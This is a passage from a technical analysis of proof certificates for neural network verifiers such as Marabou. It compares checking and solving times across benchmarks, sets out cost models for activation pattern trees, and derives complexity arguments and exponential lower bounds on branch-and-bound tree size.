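| MaxLeaky | 112 | 68 s | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| SafeNLP | 128 | 74 s | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| CERSYVE | up to 198 | 191 s | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 392 s | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
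| CORA | 1,750 | 1,278 s | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.17 |

The lower limit is probably close to the true ratio where UNSAT queries take much longer than SAT queries. In the PICID experiments, Marabou averaged 366 seconds on UNSAT queries from ACAS Xu, which would give a ratio of 0.18. On Robotics, where 91% of the queries were SAT, the simple division gives 0.58, more than ten times the lower limit.

For untrimmed certificates, the lower limits are between 0.04 and 0.08 on the four benchmarks with the smallest networks, and rise to 0.17 and 1.28 on the two with the largest. After trimming, the limits for the five benchmarks with the smallest networks are between 0.01 and 0.03 and show no trend, and only CORA falls outside that range.

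CORA's ratio falls from 1.28 to 0.17 mainly because greedy removal deletes 82% of the vectors. Skipping those vectors alone would have lowered the ratio to about 0.23. Lemmas that weren't needed for any refutation were therefore enough to make checking slower than solving.

A ratio above 1 also reduces the number of queries that Marabou can handle. If the five-hour limit covered checking as well as solving, as the results suggest, Marabou could spend only about 2.2 hours solving an average CORA query and still have time to check the answer. By the same calculation, trimming would let Marabou handle queries that take about 3.5 hours to solve without trimming.

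CORA has both the largest network and the longest runs, so the table can't show which raises the ratio. The times per vector suggest that network size matters. From ACAS Xu to CORA, checking time per vector rises about 150-fold, while solving time per vector rises about 20-fold, from 1.3 to 26 milliseconds.

### Is there a trend within one benchmark?

Separating network size from difficulty requires comparing queries on the same network. The 2022 paper by Isac and colleagues charts production and checking times in absolute and relative terms. They report that the production overhead was relatively small for all queries, so it apparently stays modest on the harder ones. But they give only an average for checking and don't say whether its share rises with solving time. The charts in the 2025 paper compare certificate sizes and running times, not checking times.

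Other figures provide only weak evidence. The 2022 average ratio for ACAS Xu is either 0.335 or 0.665, depending on how one reads it, and both are higher than the 0.17 or 0.18 for 2025. If the 2022 figure is an average of the ratios for individual queries, every query counts equally, whereas dividing average times gives long queries more weight. Lower ratios for long queries would then explain the difference, but so would the changes to the solver between 2022 and 2025 or the different set of queries.

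The slides by Duong and colleagues suggest the opposite. Marabou's checker took 785 seconds on the slowest of the 54 problems they used to compare checkers. If their usual limit of 1,000 seconds for solving and checking together applied, Marabou solved that problem in at most 215 seconds, so checking took at least 3.6 times as long as solving. But some networks in that benchmark have over 3,000 neurons, so the high ratio may again be an effect of network size.

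All 104 CORA queries in the comparison use the same network, so plotting checking time against solving time for each query would show whether the ratio of checking to solving time rises as solving time grows. Isac and colleagues have published their code and scripts, so this test would be easy to run.

### Activation pattern trees

Activation pattern trees need a different cost model because the checker solves a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) at each leaf, while the verifier may process many subqueries at once on a GPU. Suppose the GPU handles up to B subqueries in g seconds, and the checker takes r seconds per leaf and runs P processes in parallel.

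For small trees, the verifier needs only one batch per level. A balanced tree with 256 leaves has 9 levels, so the verifier needs 9 batches, but the checker must solve 256 MILPs. Doubling the number of leaves adds one batch for the verifier and doubles the checker's work, so checking time grows faster than solving time in this range. The trees in the experiments by Duong and colleagues may well be in this range, since their median sizes were 36 leaves for NeuralSAT and 180 for αβ-CROWN.

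Once the levels are much larger than B, the verifier needs about 2L/B batches for a tree with L leaves, and the checking ratio settles at

r·B / (2·g·P).

For example, if the GPU handles 1,000 subqueries per second and 64 processes each take one second per leaf, checking takes about eight times as long as solving. From this point on, the ratio doesn't depend on the number of leaves, but it still changes if the leaves get harder, because that raises r.

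How hard a leaf is to check depends on the checker's bounds. Gokavarapu proves that when a ReLU neuron's 0-or-1 variable may take fractional values, as in Gurobi's first linear program, the constraints allow exactly the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), where l and u are the bounds on the neuron's input. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, describe this triangle as the most precise relaxation that treats each neuron separately. If the verifier refuted a leaf with a relaxation that treats each neuron separately, and Gurobi's bounds are at least as tight as the verifier's, then Gurobi's first linear program also refutes the leaf and no further splits are needed.

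But APTPchecker computes its bounds once for the whole query, while a verifier can tighten them at every node. Looser bounds make the triangles larger, so Gurobi may have to split on neurons that the verifier did not split. Gurobi may also need extra splits if the verifier used constraints that link several neurons. Because of these extra splits, r has no useful upper limit.

The checker also solves each leaf separately, although neighbouring leaves differ in only a few constraints. Duong and colleagues point out that the tree suits incremental solving, in which a solver reuses its work from one leaf on the next. They write that Gurobi doesn't support this but newer software is starting to. They also suggest using the fastest verifier settings while a network is in development, then switching to settings that produce easily checked proofs once all its properties hold.

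Duong and colleagues plot how many problems each verifier solved within a given time, with and without the checker. They conclude from the shape of the curves that checking time relative to verification time varies a lot. The curves can't show whether this ratio rises with problem difficulty, because each curve sorts the problems by its own running times, so the hundredth problem on one curve may not be the hundredth on the other.

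Problems that the verifier solved but the checker didn't finish in time are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If verification took 10 seconds, a timeout at 1,000 seconds for verification and checking combined means the checking ratio was above 99. If verification took 900 seconds, the ratio may have been barely above 0.11.

### Short certificates and the NP = coNP question

A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a polynomial-size certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every no answer has one. Deciding whether some input violates a property is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in NP, and UNSAT is the no answer. Isac and colleagues point out that if every UNSAT query had such a certificate, every no answer to a problem in NP would have one too, and NP would equal coNP.

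Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they are right, every certificate format that a program can check in polynomial time has families of UNSAT queries whose certificates grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the query. This also applies to certificates made of proof vectors. Each vector is short, but the number of leaves and lemmas can still grow that fast.

If NP and coNP differ, certificate size outgrows every polynomial in the worst case. P and NP then differ too, so solving time also outgrows every polynomial, and the result doesn't show that certificates grow faster than solving time. If NP and coNP are equal, every UNSAT query has a short certificate, but finding it could still take exponential time, in which case certificates would grow more slowly than solving time.

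The argument is also about the worst case over all networks. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* shows that for two types of ReLU network, the time to verify a property is polynomial in the number of neurons if everything else about the problem stays fixed. One type is the shallow network. For example, in a network with two inputs and one layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches phase along a line in the plane, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. So at most 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable phase combinations can occur.

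For deeper networks, *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) bounds the cost of many exact methods by a constant times the number of such regions times the cost of one convex program. The maximum number of regions is exponential in the number of neurons. The paper also cites a bound on the expected number that is exponential only in the smaller of the number of neurons and the number of inputs. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which may help explain why verifiers can handle them.

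### Lower bounds on the number of leaves

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* attributes the exponential worst case of branch and bound to the NP-hardness of verification. NP-hardness implies that trees must grow faster than any polynomial only if we assume P ≠ NP. A direct lower bound doesn't need this assumption, but it applies only to a particular way of building trees.

A verifier has to split some queries into cases or change the network, because convex relaxations that treat each layer separately can't prove every true bound. Mao and colleagues give an example in which the first layer's outputs u₁ and u₂ are never both 1, although the point (1, 1) lies between outputs that do occur. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every output that occurs but 0 at (1, 1). A layer-by-layer relaxation can't exclude that point, however precise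 it is, so it can't prove any lower bound above 0. Mao and colleagues prove a similar limit for relaxations that cover any fixed number of layers.

A simple family of networks shows how many splits this can take. Each of n inputs lies between −1 and 1 and feeds two identical ReLU neurons with outputs f and f′. The network's output y, the sum of f − f′ over all n pairs, is always 0, so the query y ≥ ¼ is UNSAT.

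The triangle relaxation allows x = 0, f = ½ and f′ = 0 for any pair the verifier hasn't split. If all other inputs and neurons are 0, then y = ½ and the leaf has a solution. Splits on other pairs don't exclude this solution, because a neuron with input 0 satisfies the constraints of both phases. Every leaf therefore needs at least one split from each of the n pairs, so every leaf has depth at least n and the binary tree has at least 2ⁿ leaves.

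Lemmas remove at most one of these levels. As long as two pairs remain unsplit, the slack in either one is enough to satisfy the query. The variables of the other pair can then take every value they take in the real network, so the ReLU rules cannot tighten their bounds. The tree therefore still needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves. With 30 inputs and 60 neurons, that is over 500 million leaves, whose dense vectors take up about 520 GB.

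PICID can use a conflict clause to apply one refutation in many places, so its search isn't a plain tree. This reuse doesn't help much in this family. Each refutation depends on phases from at least n − 1 pairs, so its clause excludes at most one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ of all phase combinations. The certificate therefore again needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ refutations.

Researchers have proved related bounds for integer programs, some of which hold even if each split can use any linear combination of the variables. For one family of programs with n variables, every tree has at least 2ⁿ/n leaves, although the programs' descriptions are also exponentially long. A later result gives a family of programs with short descriptions whose trees still grow faster than any polynomial. Not every integer program corresponds to a ReLU query of similar size, so these bounds don't automatically apply to ReLU queries.

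A lower bound on tree size is also a lower bound on the running time of any verifier that searches through such trees, but it doesn't bound the running time of other verifiers. For example, in the family of duplicate neurons, a relaxation that covers both neurons of a pair jointly includes the equation f = f′ and refutes the query without any splits. This fits a result by Mao and colleagues that relaxations of single neurons need more pieces to settle a query than joint relaxations of several neurons.

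Here certificate cost can grow exponentially faster than solving cost. A verifier that uses the stronger relaxation solves the query in one step, but if its certificate format allows only case splits and single-neuron reasoning, it then has to write at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves. If the format is an activation pattern tree instead, the verifier writes a tree without splits, and the checker has to do the exponential search unless its solver also finds the duplicates. To avoid this, a format needs a rule for each kind of reasoning the verifier uses, such as a rule that allows a constraint on two neurons if the certificate includes a short proof that it holds.
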